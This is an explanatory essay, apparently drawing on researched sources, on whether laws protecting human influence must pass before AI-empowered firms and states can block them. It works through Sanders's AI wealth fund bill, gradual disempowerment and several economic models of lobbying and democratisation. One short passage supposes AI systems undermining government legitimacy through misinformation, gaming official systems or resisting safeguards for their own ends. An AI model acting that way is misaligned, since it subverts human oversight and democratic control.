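# Must safeguards for human influence be enacted before AI-empowered actors can block them?

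## What is the argument that safeguards must come first?

Some researchers and campaigners argue that legislatures must soon pass laws protecting ordinary people's influence over the economy and the state, because artificial intelligence will later make such laws impossible to pass. Companies and governments that gain from AI may grow stronger as it spreads, while workers and voters grow weaker, so a law that could pass this year might have no chance in ten years. Human influence here means the ability of people in general to shape what economies and governments do through votes, work, spending and protest. A safeguard is a law, institution or binding rule meant to preserve that ability. Opponents can block a safeguard by preventing, weakening, delaying or repealing it.

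### A fund for every citizen

A bill from June 2026 shows one form a safeguard might take and a problem it could face. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the American public half of each company. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund holding these shares would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms do not yet make a profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

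The bill would give citizens a say in how companies are run as well as money, which is why it counts as a safeguard and not just a welfare scheme. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could try to stop company decisions that threatened large numbers of jobs.

To become law, a bill like this has to get through committees, win a majority in the House and, for most legislation, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Each stage is a veto point, where one body or a minority can stop the bill. Congress can pass some tax measures with a simple Senate majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but the president can still veto them.

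Roll Call rated the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. They lost control in the November 2026 midterms. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That leaves them four senators short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and eleven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Sanders would also have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

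Party control and Senate arithmetic are enough to explain this, so it is not yet a case of AI money stopping a safeguard. The industry's attitude is also mixed. OpenAI has itself suggested a public wealth fund, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income. Even President Trump has talked of giving the public "pieces" of the industry. Yet Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "was not enthusiastic" about his version. Sanders, who is not a neutral source, attributed this to executives not wanting the public to be able to refuse their projects. If he is right, companies object most to the public's power to refuse, which is the part of the bill that matters most for human influence.

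Now suppose Congress had passed the fund in 2026 and the companies wanted it repealed in 2036. They would need the committees, the 60 votes and the signature, and the fund's defenders could block them at any one of these steps. Veto points protect whatever law already exists, which is why people who want safeguards early care so much about the order of events.

### Gradual disempowerment

Much of the reasoning about why humans might lose their influence goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted a version as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In the paper, gradual disempowerment means the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, without any sudden takeover.

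The argument starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP and pay for work around 60%. Firms mostly have to please people to get customers and pay people to produce anything. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and soldiers and clerks can refuse orders.

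If AI removes the need for people, Kulveit and colleagues argue, this unintended steering goes, and the deliberate kind weakens with it. A strike does little to a company that can run without the strikers. They point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and can afford to pay them less attention. (Drago and Laine have made a related case under the name "the intelligence curse".)

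Economic power can also shape policy through lobbying, campaign donations or corruption, and the resulting policy can bring more economic power. A company that saves money by replacing workers has a reason to spend some of it on getting rules that let it replace more, and the savings from each success fund the next effort. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of work to shape policy and public attitudes as a precedent. This cycle doesn't require a conspiracy or even lobbying, because a politician whose district depends on data centres will protect them anyway.

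This is a conceptual argument that draws on historical parallels, and it does not measure what AI has done to anyone's political influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American GDP as remarkably stable for over a century, which suggests that the process has not got far. The mechanism they describe would operate if AI took over most human work, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

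They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They list progressive taxation of AI revenue among their measures, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that forgoes the gains from AI may fall behind one that does not. Another of their objections applies to a fund like Sanders's. People who live on state payments no longer finance the state, so they lose influence over it while becoming dependent on it.

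### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues do not say when laws would have to pass. Other writers add a deadline. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, describes AI's advantages compounding for those who control it, with political correction too slow or too easy to capture to interrupt the process before it sustains itself. Spelled out in full, the closing-window argument needs five premises:

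1. Safeguards need political leverage, meaning something a group can give, withhold or threaten that makes lawmakers respond to it.
2. Firms and states that rely on AI, and perhaps AI systems themselves, gain the power to block safeguards.
3. Ordinary people lose leverage over the same period.
4. A safeguard that passes early survives later attempts to repeal it or hollow it out.
5. Early rules are good enough to be worth having.

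The premises about leverage and blocking rest on a distinction between formal power, which comes from law and office, and informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. (Political economists call these *de jure* and *de facto* power.) A citizen in 2040 may have the same voting rights she has now, but the argument concerns whether citizens will still have enough informal power to back up those rights.

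If opponents gain power while ordinary people lose it, delay makes safeguards harder to enact. But this alone does not show that acting early helps. A law that companies get repealed in 2032 protects people for only a few years, and a bad law that nobody can repeal may be worse than none. Legislators can make a law last by entrenching it, which means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, but that also makes its mistakes harder to fix.

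Sanders's bill shows the problem. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026; the payment would actually be yearly), Reason objects that the tax would reach far beyond the AI laboratories, to companies such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. It would also probably depress the valuations on which the $7 trillion rests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". Even if Thierer is wrong, giving seven people half the votes in every large AI company would be dangerous if they were the wrong people.

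The opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that companies know far more about their products than regulators do, so regulators find it hard not to defer to them. Early rules might be especially vulnerable, since hardly anyone outside the companies understands the technology at that stage.

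The five premises are factual claims that evidence can support or undercut. Each has to be tested separately, because strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another.

### Who would do the blocking

The firms, states and AI systems that might block a safeguard have different tools. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats people, states, enterprises and AI as four separate holders of power, lists lobbying, political donations, regulatory capture and ownership of infrastructure such as cloud computing among the ways enterprises can influence states. Firms and rich individuals can also fund super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates. Sanders complained in June 2026 that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents made it harder to have an honest conversation with them. AI companies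 disagree about regulation, however, and fund campaigns both for and against it.

A state does not need to lobby against a safeguard, because it can decline to pass the law. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues, drawing on work in international political economy, that states have an incentive to remove any barrier that might reduce their national power, most clearly in the United States and China. On this view, a government might block a safeguard because a rival country had no such rule, even if no company had asked it to.

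AI systems are the hardest actors to fit into this argument. *The Digital Gorilla* describes two sources of their power over the state. They can act faster than regulation can keep up, and they can undermine a government's legitimacy by spreading misinformation or gaming official systems. A system can have these effects without wanting anything. Most of the near-term concern is about companies and governments using AI to persuade voters or draft laws, which increases the power of those who use it. An AI system that resisted a safeguard for its own ends would be a different problem, and evidence about one problem should not be taken as evidence about the other.

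Blocking a law is also much easier than passing one. Suppose a bill must clear four independent stages, with an 80% chance at each. It would pass about 41% of the time. An opponent who cuts the odds at one stage to 20% lowers that to about 10%. If the same opponent backed its own bill with the same starting odds, guaranteeing success at one stage would raise the bill's chance of passing only to 51%. Real stages are not independent, but blocking is still easier, so an industry could be very good at stopping laws even if it is rather bad at getting its own passed.

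This matters for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, while a federal ceiling overrides them. A company that wants a ceiling on state AI laws has to get it through Congress, where the veto points make it harder to pass.

### Two windows

The closing-window argument can refer to the period in which a safeguard can still pass politically (the enactment window) or the period in which a safeguard, once in force, could still be made to work technically (the enforcement window). Barnett (2026) makes this distinction in *The Closing Window*, where he asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and treats the spread of untracked chips separately from the growing influence of AI companies.

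The chance to pass a safeguard and the chance to enforce it may end at different times. A government could probably still collect a tax on AI companies in 2040, since shares and accounts leave records, though it would have to deal with firms moving abroad (Sanders's bill has provisions against that). But by then it might not be able to find the votes for the tax. For a limit on who may train powerful models, strong public support might arrive only after the means to train them had spread too widely to police.

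### Alarm may open the window

The main counterargument is that safeguards may become easier to pass as AI grows. People who lose jobs to AI, or watch it cause a disaster, may demand laws they would have ignored a few years earlier. Such events raise the issue's salience, meaning how much voters notice it and let it affect their vote. An industry has less influence over an issue that decides elections than over one that nobody follows.

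There are signs of this already. Fortune (2026) described Americans as increasingly disillusioned with AI when Sanders released his bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026), reports that in an exit poll five months later, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, agrees that the window is narrowing, but expects that serious international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. It also warns that the European Union's AI Act, an early law, may be premature and lock institutions into the wrong path. Someone who accepts both points might prefer to wait, or at least to prepare laws now and pass them after a shock.

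Defenders of the closing-window argument can answer that people are most alarmed by whatever is most visible. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre is not necessarily asking for a say in how AI companies run the economy. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that keep attending to visible crises at the expense of slow structural ones. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past recovery in 15 to 20 years, and the standard remedies only delay this to 25 to 35 years. These numbers depend on the assumptions of a single-author workshop paper, so they illustrate the worry but do little to confirm it.

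Laws prompted by alarm about AI also have to pass the same veto points as any other law. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' territory, an old kind of obstruction that doesn't depend on AI money. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills in the Congress that sits from January 2027, but with one party holding Congress and the other the White House, it calls their scope and timing uncertain.

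## How does economic power become the power to block a law?

Committee chairs can stop a bill to protect their own jurisdiction, without help from industry. The closing-window argument depends specifically on money earned from AI becoming influence over lawmakers. Economists have modelled such links since the 1960s, mostly to study tariffs, landowners and kings. Reform gets harder over time in some of these models and easier in others.

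### Small groups with a lot to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. A law that helps a million people helps them whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Five companies that would each lose a billion dollars from the same law have much less reason to do so, because each has enough at stake to act alone and the others would notice if it did nothing.

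Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, build a formal model on this idea, in which a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete over whether employers may hold wages below the market rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a million workers each produce 100 a year for 1,000 employers, and that competition between employers would push wages up to the full 100. If the employers hold wages down, each worker produces 90 and is paid 60% of it, which is 54, a loss of 46. The employers gain 36 million in total, or 36,000 each. The workers lose more in total, 46 million, but each employer has nearly 800 times as much at stake as each worker.

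In the model, employers therefore spend money on politics and workers spend none. Workers still have some power because they can vote in a democracy and sometimes manage to organise anyway, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as a matter of chance.

Sanders's bill would also spread its benefits widely and concentrate its costs. It promises each American about $1,000 a year, which is welcome but not enough to justify campaigning every evening. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion would lose $500 billion.

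### What a contribution can buy

Once a group has organised, it can offer politicians money. In Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1992, published in 1994), industries bid for tariffs with campaign contributions. Politicians care about both the contributions and voters' welfare, and they choose the policy that gives them the best combination.

Suppose blocking a safeguard is worth $15 billion to AI companies and costs everyone else $17 billion, so society is $2 billion worse off. If politicians value a dollar of contributions and a dollar of public welfare equally, the companies have to offer just over $2 billion, and they will pay it. If politicians value a dollar of welfare 50 times as much as a dollar of contributions, the price rises to $100 billion, which is more than the companies would gain, so they give up.

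The second case may be closer to the truth. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) tested the model in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*, using data on American trade protection in 1983. They estimated that the government valued welfare between 50 and 88 times as highly as contributions. On those figures, campaign money alone could not buy many policies that seriously harmed the country.

But when they weigh welfare, the politicians in this model look only at the total. If blocking the safeguard were worth $15 billion to the companies and cost everyone else exactly $15 billion, the total would not change, and a small contribution would be enough to block it however much the politicians cared about welfare. Many safeguards, including a public wealth fund, are largely transfers of this kind. The estimate also comes from trade barriers of more than 40 years ago and doesn't cover other sources of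 influence, such as a company's threat to build its data centre in another state.

Song (2008), also titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that the original model ignores how trade laws pass through a legislature. The model also gives lobbies full power to set the agenda. Leaving out the legislature matters a lot for blocking, because a lobby may need to win at only one veto point to stop a law.

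### A lobbying contest in numbers

In a Tullock contest, a simple model named after Gordon Tullock, reformers and blockers each decide how much to spend on a fight over one bill. The reformers' chance of winning equals their share of total spending, so reformers who spend 30 against 70 win 30% of the time. Let V_R be what the law is worth to the reformers and V_B what stopping it is worth to the blockers.

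Each side goes on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. If the reformers spend x_R and the blockers x_B, this gives two conditions:

- V_R × x_B / (x_R + x_B)² = 1
- V_B × x_R / (x_R + x_B)² = 1

Dividing one by the other shows that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, so reform wins with probability V_R / (V_R + V_B). The table keeps the reformers' stake, V_R, at 100 and raises the blockers' stake, V_B.

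| Blockers' stake | Reformers spend | Blockers spend | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 67% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 200 | 22 | 44 | 33% |
| 400 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| 800 | 10 | 79 | 11% |

The law is worth as much to the reformers in the last row as in the first, but they spend less than half as much on it because each dollar now has so little effect. When the blockers' stake grows from 100 to 800, their spending only triples. An industry's lobbying budget is therefore a poor guide to how much it would spend if it had to.

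These numbers assume that each side acts as one person, which overstates the reformers' chances. If their stake of 100 were spread evenly over a million people who each acted alone, the stake that counted would be one person's share, and reform would have about a one in a million chance against blockers with 100 at stake. Unions, charities and parties exist partly to overcome this problem. If they can mobilise a fifth of the public's interest, the effective stake is 20, and reform has a 17% chance against blockers with 100 at stake, instead of 50%, and a 5% chance against blockers with 400, instead of 20%.

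Companies free-ride too. If four equal companies had 400 at stake in total and each lobbied only for itself, together they would fight only as hard as one company with 100 at stake. That's one reason to set up a trade association or a shared super PAC.

Salience, by contrast, helps reformers. When voters follow an issue, they can vote a politician out over it without spending any money, so more of the public's stake counts. If salience raised the reformers' effective stake from 20 to 80, their chance of winning against blockers with 400 at stake would rise from 5% to 17%, so they would still usually lose.

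### Voters who would gain and still say no

Reform can also fail when nobody lobbies against it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example that amounts to a vote among 100 people. Forty work in an industry that would gain from a reform, and 60 work in one that would shrink. Twenty of those 60 would move to the growing industry and end up better off, so 60 of the 100 would benefit. Each winner would gain 0.2 and each loser would lose 0.2.

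But the workers in the shrinking industry do not know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.07. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, although 60 people would have benefited from it. Everyone in the example is rational and risk-neutral.

The same uncertainty can make voters pass a reform that most of them later regret, but they can repeal it once they have seen what it does. Voters who reject a good reform don't find out what it would have done, so they will reject it again. This favors the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik use this bias to explain why business groups in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their countries to trade and then defended the policy once authoritarian governments had imposed it.

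Safeguards against AI fit this pattern up to a point. A paralegal in 2026 cannot tell whether AI will take her job or raise her pay, or whether a limit on automation would help her, so she may well leave things as they are. But rejecting a safeguard, unlike rejecting a trade reform, does not preserve the old economy, because AI arrives anyway. In a few years the paralegal will know how AI has affected her, and if she has lost her job she may change her vote. This is a reason to expect support for safeguards to grow, but it only helps if she still has political leverage by then.

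A 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* points out that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards, and that they will then vote to keep it. The lack of a safeguard can have the same effect. Although delay shows some people what they have lost, it also gives others, such as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI or a saver whose pension depends on AI shares, a new reason to oppose limits on the industry.

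Fernandez and Rodrik add that voters may turn down a reform they like if they expect a later vote to reverse it, because they would go through the trouble of adjusting for little benefit. So a safeguard that looks easy to repeal will be harder to pass. Promises to compensate the losers can also fail, since a majority that already has its reform may have no reason to keep paying. AI companies might accept a tax in exchange for freedom to automate, but neither side could be sure that the other would keep the bargain.

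### Rulers who fear change

Some people block change to keep power, even when the change would make them richer. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that some nineteenth-century rulers resisted railways and factories, which would have given them more to tax, because new technology unsettles society and can make a ruler easier to replace.

In the model, a ruler decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace him. He has an advantage over his challengers, μ, which is γ times as large if he keeps the technology out. But citizens resent a ruler who denies them growth. He allows the technology when

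α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The bracket on the left is the ruler's chance of survival if he allows the technology, and the right-hand side is his chance if he blocks it (neither can go below 0 or above 1). Suppose the technology raises output by 10%, so α is 1.1, and γ is 3. A ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) has a 50% chance of survival if he allows the technology and 40% if he blocks it, so he allows it. If μ is 0.15, his chance is 65% if he allows it and 85% if he blocks it. He blocks it, because 10% more revenue does not make up for the added risk. If μ is 0.5, he is certain to survive either way, so he allows the technology and taxes the proceeds.

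Rulers with a moderately secure hold on power are therefore the most likely to block change, because they fear it and are strong enough to stay in power by resisting it. Acemoglu and Robinson place the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary in this group, and the better-protected aristocracies of Britain and, later, Germany among the more secure, though they call this reading of history speculative. They also show that rulers are more likely to block change when holding office brings them other income, such as rents from land, and less likely when a foreign power threatens to invade.

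This model fits AI awkwardly, because its elite blocks a technology, whereas AI companies promote one and block the rules on it. Acemoglu and Robinson also distinguish their theory from theories about interest groups that protect their profits. Their elite holds political power, and if it could be sure of keeping that power, it could let the economy change and then tax the winners, which a company can't do.

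The model is more useful here if the change that threatens those in charge is the safeguard rather than the technology. A safeguard may do little for output, at least in the short run, and in the model anyone with an advantage to lose resists a change that brings no growth, except a ruler so secure that nothing could dislodge him. This would mean that a completely dominant AI industry might stop fighting safeguards, but a safeguard that threatens nobody's position may do little to protect human influence.

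The part about foreign threats applies directly to governments. Russia's rulers accepted industrialization after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's did so after pressure from the United States and European powers. A government that fears a rival's AI is in much the same position.

### Safeguards that work only on paper

Passing a safeguard gives people formal power, but its opponents may respond by buying more informal power. This is the main result of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model. In the model, democracy gives citizens a fixed advantage in each contest with the elite, and the elite can spend money to overcome it. Suppose the vote is worth 30 units of power to citizens, each dollar buys the elite one unit, and the elite has ten members. Each member then spends $3 more than before, and the elite gets its way just as often as it did without democracy.

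The offset is exact because an extra dollar costs the elite the same under either system and the prize is the same, so its members spend until they have the same lead over the citizens as before. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the offset is only partial. Acemoglu and Robinson also acknowledge that the exact result depends on some convenient assumptions, for instance that the cost of political spending rises in a straight line.

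One historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, and landowners responded with disenfranchisement, intimidation, lynching and restrictions on workers' freedom to move. The low-wage plantation economy survived well into the twentieth century.

Similarly, Congress could create Sanders's fund, and AI companies could then try to influence who is nominated and confirmed to its seven seats and what jobs the commissioners hope to get afterwards. The public would formally own half of each company but have much less than half of the control.

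Giving citizens a stronger formal advantage does not always help them. In the version of the model with a full offset, a bigger advantage makes the elite win more often over some range, because they lose more under democracy and so spend more to get rid of it. If the advantage is large enough, the elite can stop finding it worthwhile to spend anything, and democracy lasts. A plan to start with a modest safeguard and build on it could therefore pass through a range where strengthening the safeguard makes the elite more likely to win.

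To give a reform a better chance of working, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest also limiting the elite's ability to turn money into power, or reducing what the elite gains by winning. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and was accompanied by the abolition of trading monopolies and privileges, which cut the rewards for controlling the state. Sanders's fund would do some of this by itself, since owners who keep only half the profits have less to fight for. If it cut the blockers' stake in the next contest from 400 to 200, the reformers' chance of winning would rise from 20% to 33%.

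### What would make the window close?

Neither of Acemoglu and Robinson's models implies a deadline. In their 2008 paper, society can alternate between democracy and elite rule indefinitely, because the gains from holding power stay constant and chance sometimes favours citizens. In the version of the 2006 model where rulers also receive land rents, change can even become more likely over time. Some rulers who block technology lose power anyway, their successors allow a little of it, and eventually the economy may become productive enough that rulers no longer benefit from blocking. The models would imply a deadline only if one also assumed that those who block change gain more and more from doing so.

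In the lobbying contest, the chance of reform falls only if the blockers' stake grows faster than the reformers' effective stake. Suppose the blockers start with 50 and the reformers with 20, which gives reform a 29% chance, and the blockers' stake then doubles four times to 800. If the reformers' effective stake stays at 20, the chance of reform drops to 2%. If it also doubles each time, the chance stays at 29%. If it triples each time, because people see how AI is affecting their jobs and towns, the chance rises to 67%.

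People's stake in a safeguard could well grow that fast, since those who are losing their influence have a great deal to lose. But the contest assumes that each side can pay for as much effort as it wants to make. Suppose instead that the reformers can afford to spend only 10, however much they care, against blockers with 100 at stake. The blockers do best by spending about 22, and reform wins 32% of the time. If the reformers lose income and can afford only 5, their chance falls to 22%, just when they need the law more. So the claim that ordinary people will lose leverage does separate work in the closing-window argument, and it could close the window even if the blockers gained nothing. (Votes do not depend on income in this way, and neither does the threat of unrest, which is central to models of why elites extended the vote.)

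The blockers also have to stay together. If reformers have 100 at stake and blockers have 400, reform has a 20% chance. That chance rises to 25% if companies with a quarter of the blockers' stake stay out of the fight, and to 40% if those companies join the reformers and spend as much for reform as they would have spent against it. Another industry that AI threatens, such as publishing, could also raise the chance by joining the reformers. Some AI companies already pay for campaigns in favour of regulation, so the size of the industry is a poor measure of how strong the blocking side is. But companies that change sides usually want something in return. In George Stigler's theory of regulation, industries seek out rules that serve them, so these companies would want a law that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them.

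## Do people lose political leverage when their labour is no longer needed?

Ordinary people cannot outspend a large industry, but they can strike, refuse orders, withhold taxes, riot and vote. Most of these actions give them leverage because governments or employers need the people taking them, and the closing-window argument rests on the assumption that AI will end that need. No country has reached that point, so most of the evidence comes from history, especially from the reforms that gave poorer people the vote and from governments that are funded by oil and need little from their citizens.

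### Why elites gave away the vote

Britain's ruling class extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although doing so cost it money. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, while governments introduced free schooling, pensions and health insurance. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution, and that it had to give up power as well as money because nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying.

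In their model, the rich hold power and the poor can revolt only in some years, such as when a slump or a lost war has brought people onto the streets. The rich can offer money in those years, but the poor know the payments will stop once the threat of revolt passes.

Suppose the heaviest workable tax on the rich would give each poor person an extra 10 a year, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. An extra 10 every year is then worth 100 today. Democracy gives each poor person this, because the poor are the majority and set the tax. Suppose a revolt, which destroys much of the country's wealth, is worth only 40 to each of them. If the rich keep power, they pay each poor person the 10 only in years when revolt is possible.

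| Share of later years in which revolt is possible | Value of the payments to a poor person | Enough to prevent a revolt worth 40? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No |
| 10% | 19 | No |
| 33% | 40 | Just |
| 50% | 55 | Yes |

When revolt is possible only one year in ten, payments cannot prevent it, so the rich extend the vote. When it is possible every other year, payments are enough and the rich stay in charge. Oddly, then, people who can threaten the elite more often get welfare instead of the vote.

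Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with well-organised workers and the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state and conceded full democracy only in 1919, while Britain, with weak unions and no strong socialist party, extended the vote. They make a similar point about South Korea, which redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter by 1953. Both governments feared communism, and neither country became a democracy until much later. Cash payments funded by AI could have the same effect if a government found it easier to calm protests by sending everyone a cheque than by giving them a say.

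The model also gives some support to people who want safeguards quickly. Suppose, as in the top row of the table, that people can revolt this year but know that automated policing will make revolt impossible from next year. A promise of money is worth only 10, because the payments will stop, so people should insist on formal power while they can still threaten revolt. By next year, the rich will have no reason to offer them anything.

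This only helps if the formal power lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, because excluding people again is difficult once parties have formed. In this example, a vote that the elite could take back after three years would be worth 27, less than the revolt. It would have to last five years to be worth more. A safeguard that people win in their last year of strength is therefore a poor bargain if their opponents can soon repeal it.

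### Was it really fear?

The timing of the British reforms fits the theory quite well. Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote several times in the 1850s, but the House of Commons saw no need for it and was largely hostile. Parliament passed a more radical version in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Earl Grey, who introduced the first reform in 1831, had said openly, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

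Other explanations are possible but seem weaker. A growing belief in equality among the elite would not easily explain why Sweden and Germany democratised long after Britain and France, since Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century. Nor would the hope of winning grateful new voters easily explain why Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Act, which expanded the electorate far more in the towns than in the countryside, where their support lay. They lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changing values probably explain why British women got the vote, since they think this had little effect on how much the rich paid. So elites sometimes share power without being afraid, at least when it costs them little, but a safeguard that took half the shares of the largest AI companies would cost the owners a lot.

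Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolution helped bring about the 1832 Reform Act. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in much of England burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. The riots peaked between two general elections. The second election was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, with the Whigs and Radicals for it and nearly all the Tories against it. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies, and checked whether constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the reformers.

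Each extra riot nearby went with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats, after allowing for its earlier results, its economy and how much control a local patron had over it. Across all constituencies, the reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although their figure, a rise to 48.1%, is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give estimates of the riots' effect that are two to five times as large.

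Places that were already turning towards reform may also have had more riots. Aidt and Franck addressed this by using travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village from which the riots spread along main roads, to predict how many riots a place had. They also found that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and that riots 50 to 75 km away had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that nearby riots changed how people voted, but it cannot show exactly what voters were afraid of.

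The rioters resembled the workers in the closing-window argument. They were landless labourers on short contracts, and machines were taking over some of their work. They still had leverage, because they could burn haystacks whether or not anyone needed their labour. But that leverage mainly benefited other people. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding property owners, and farm labourers still could not vote. Parliament meanwhile sent troops to put the riots down.

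Factors other than fear also mattered. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines how members of parliament voted in March 1831, when the reform bill passed by a single vote. It finds that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important part, as did some members' hopes of political gain. If that holds more generally, people who could no longer threaten anyone would keep some influence. But *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

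### Governments that live on oil

The rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues use as a parallel need only a few of their citizens to produce the oil they live on. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sets out three ways in which oil wealth might keep a country authoritarian:

- The government can tax people lightly and spend generously, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can also use the money to stop independent groups from forming.
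- It can spend more on soldiers and police.
- The economy can grow without the education and specialised jobs that elsewhere give workers confidence and bargaining power.

If AI did most of a country's work, its people could still be educated, but their skills would no longer give them much bargaining power.

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP, that is about 1.6 points. He also found at least limited support for all three explanations.

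Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This weakens his finding, because countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. To address this objection, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil to block democracy, and judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

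Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil's effects. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts and the money went to them.

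From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo looked at whether oil countries became more democratic, which most did, when the useful question was whether they did so more slowly than other countries.

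The reply is convincing about recent decades, with one reservation. Many countries became democratic after 1980 while most of the Middle East did not, and oil may not be the only reason. Comparing each country with its own past does not control for other causes that affected only that region in that period.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the money. They detected an effect when governments controlled the oil but not when foreign companies did. This raises a concern about proposals to bring AI profits into public hands, including Sanders's fund, although his fund would pay citizens directly and leave the government less to spend on patronage than oil revenue does. It also suggests that, even if AI companies had no political ambitions, a government that drew most of its revenue from a few of them would have reason to block safeguards that reduced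 their profits.

### Does the comparison fit democracies?

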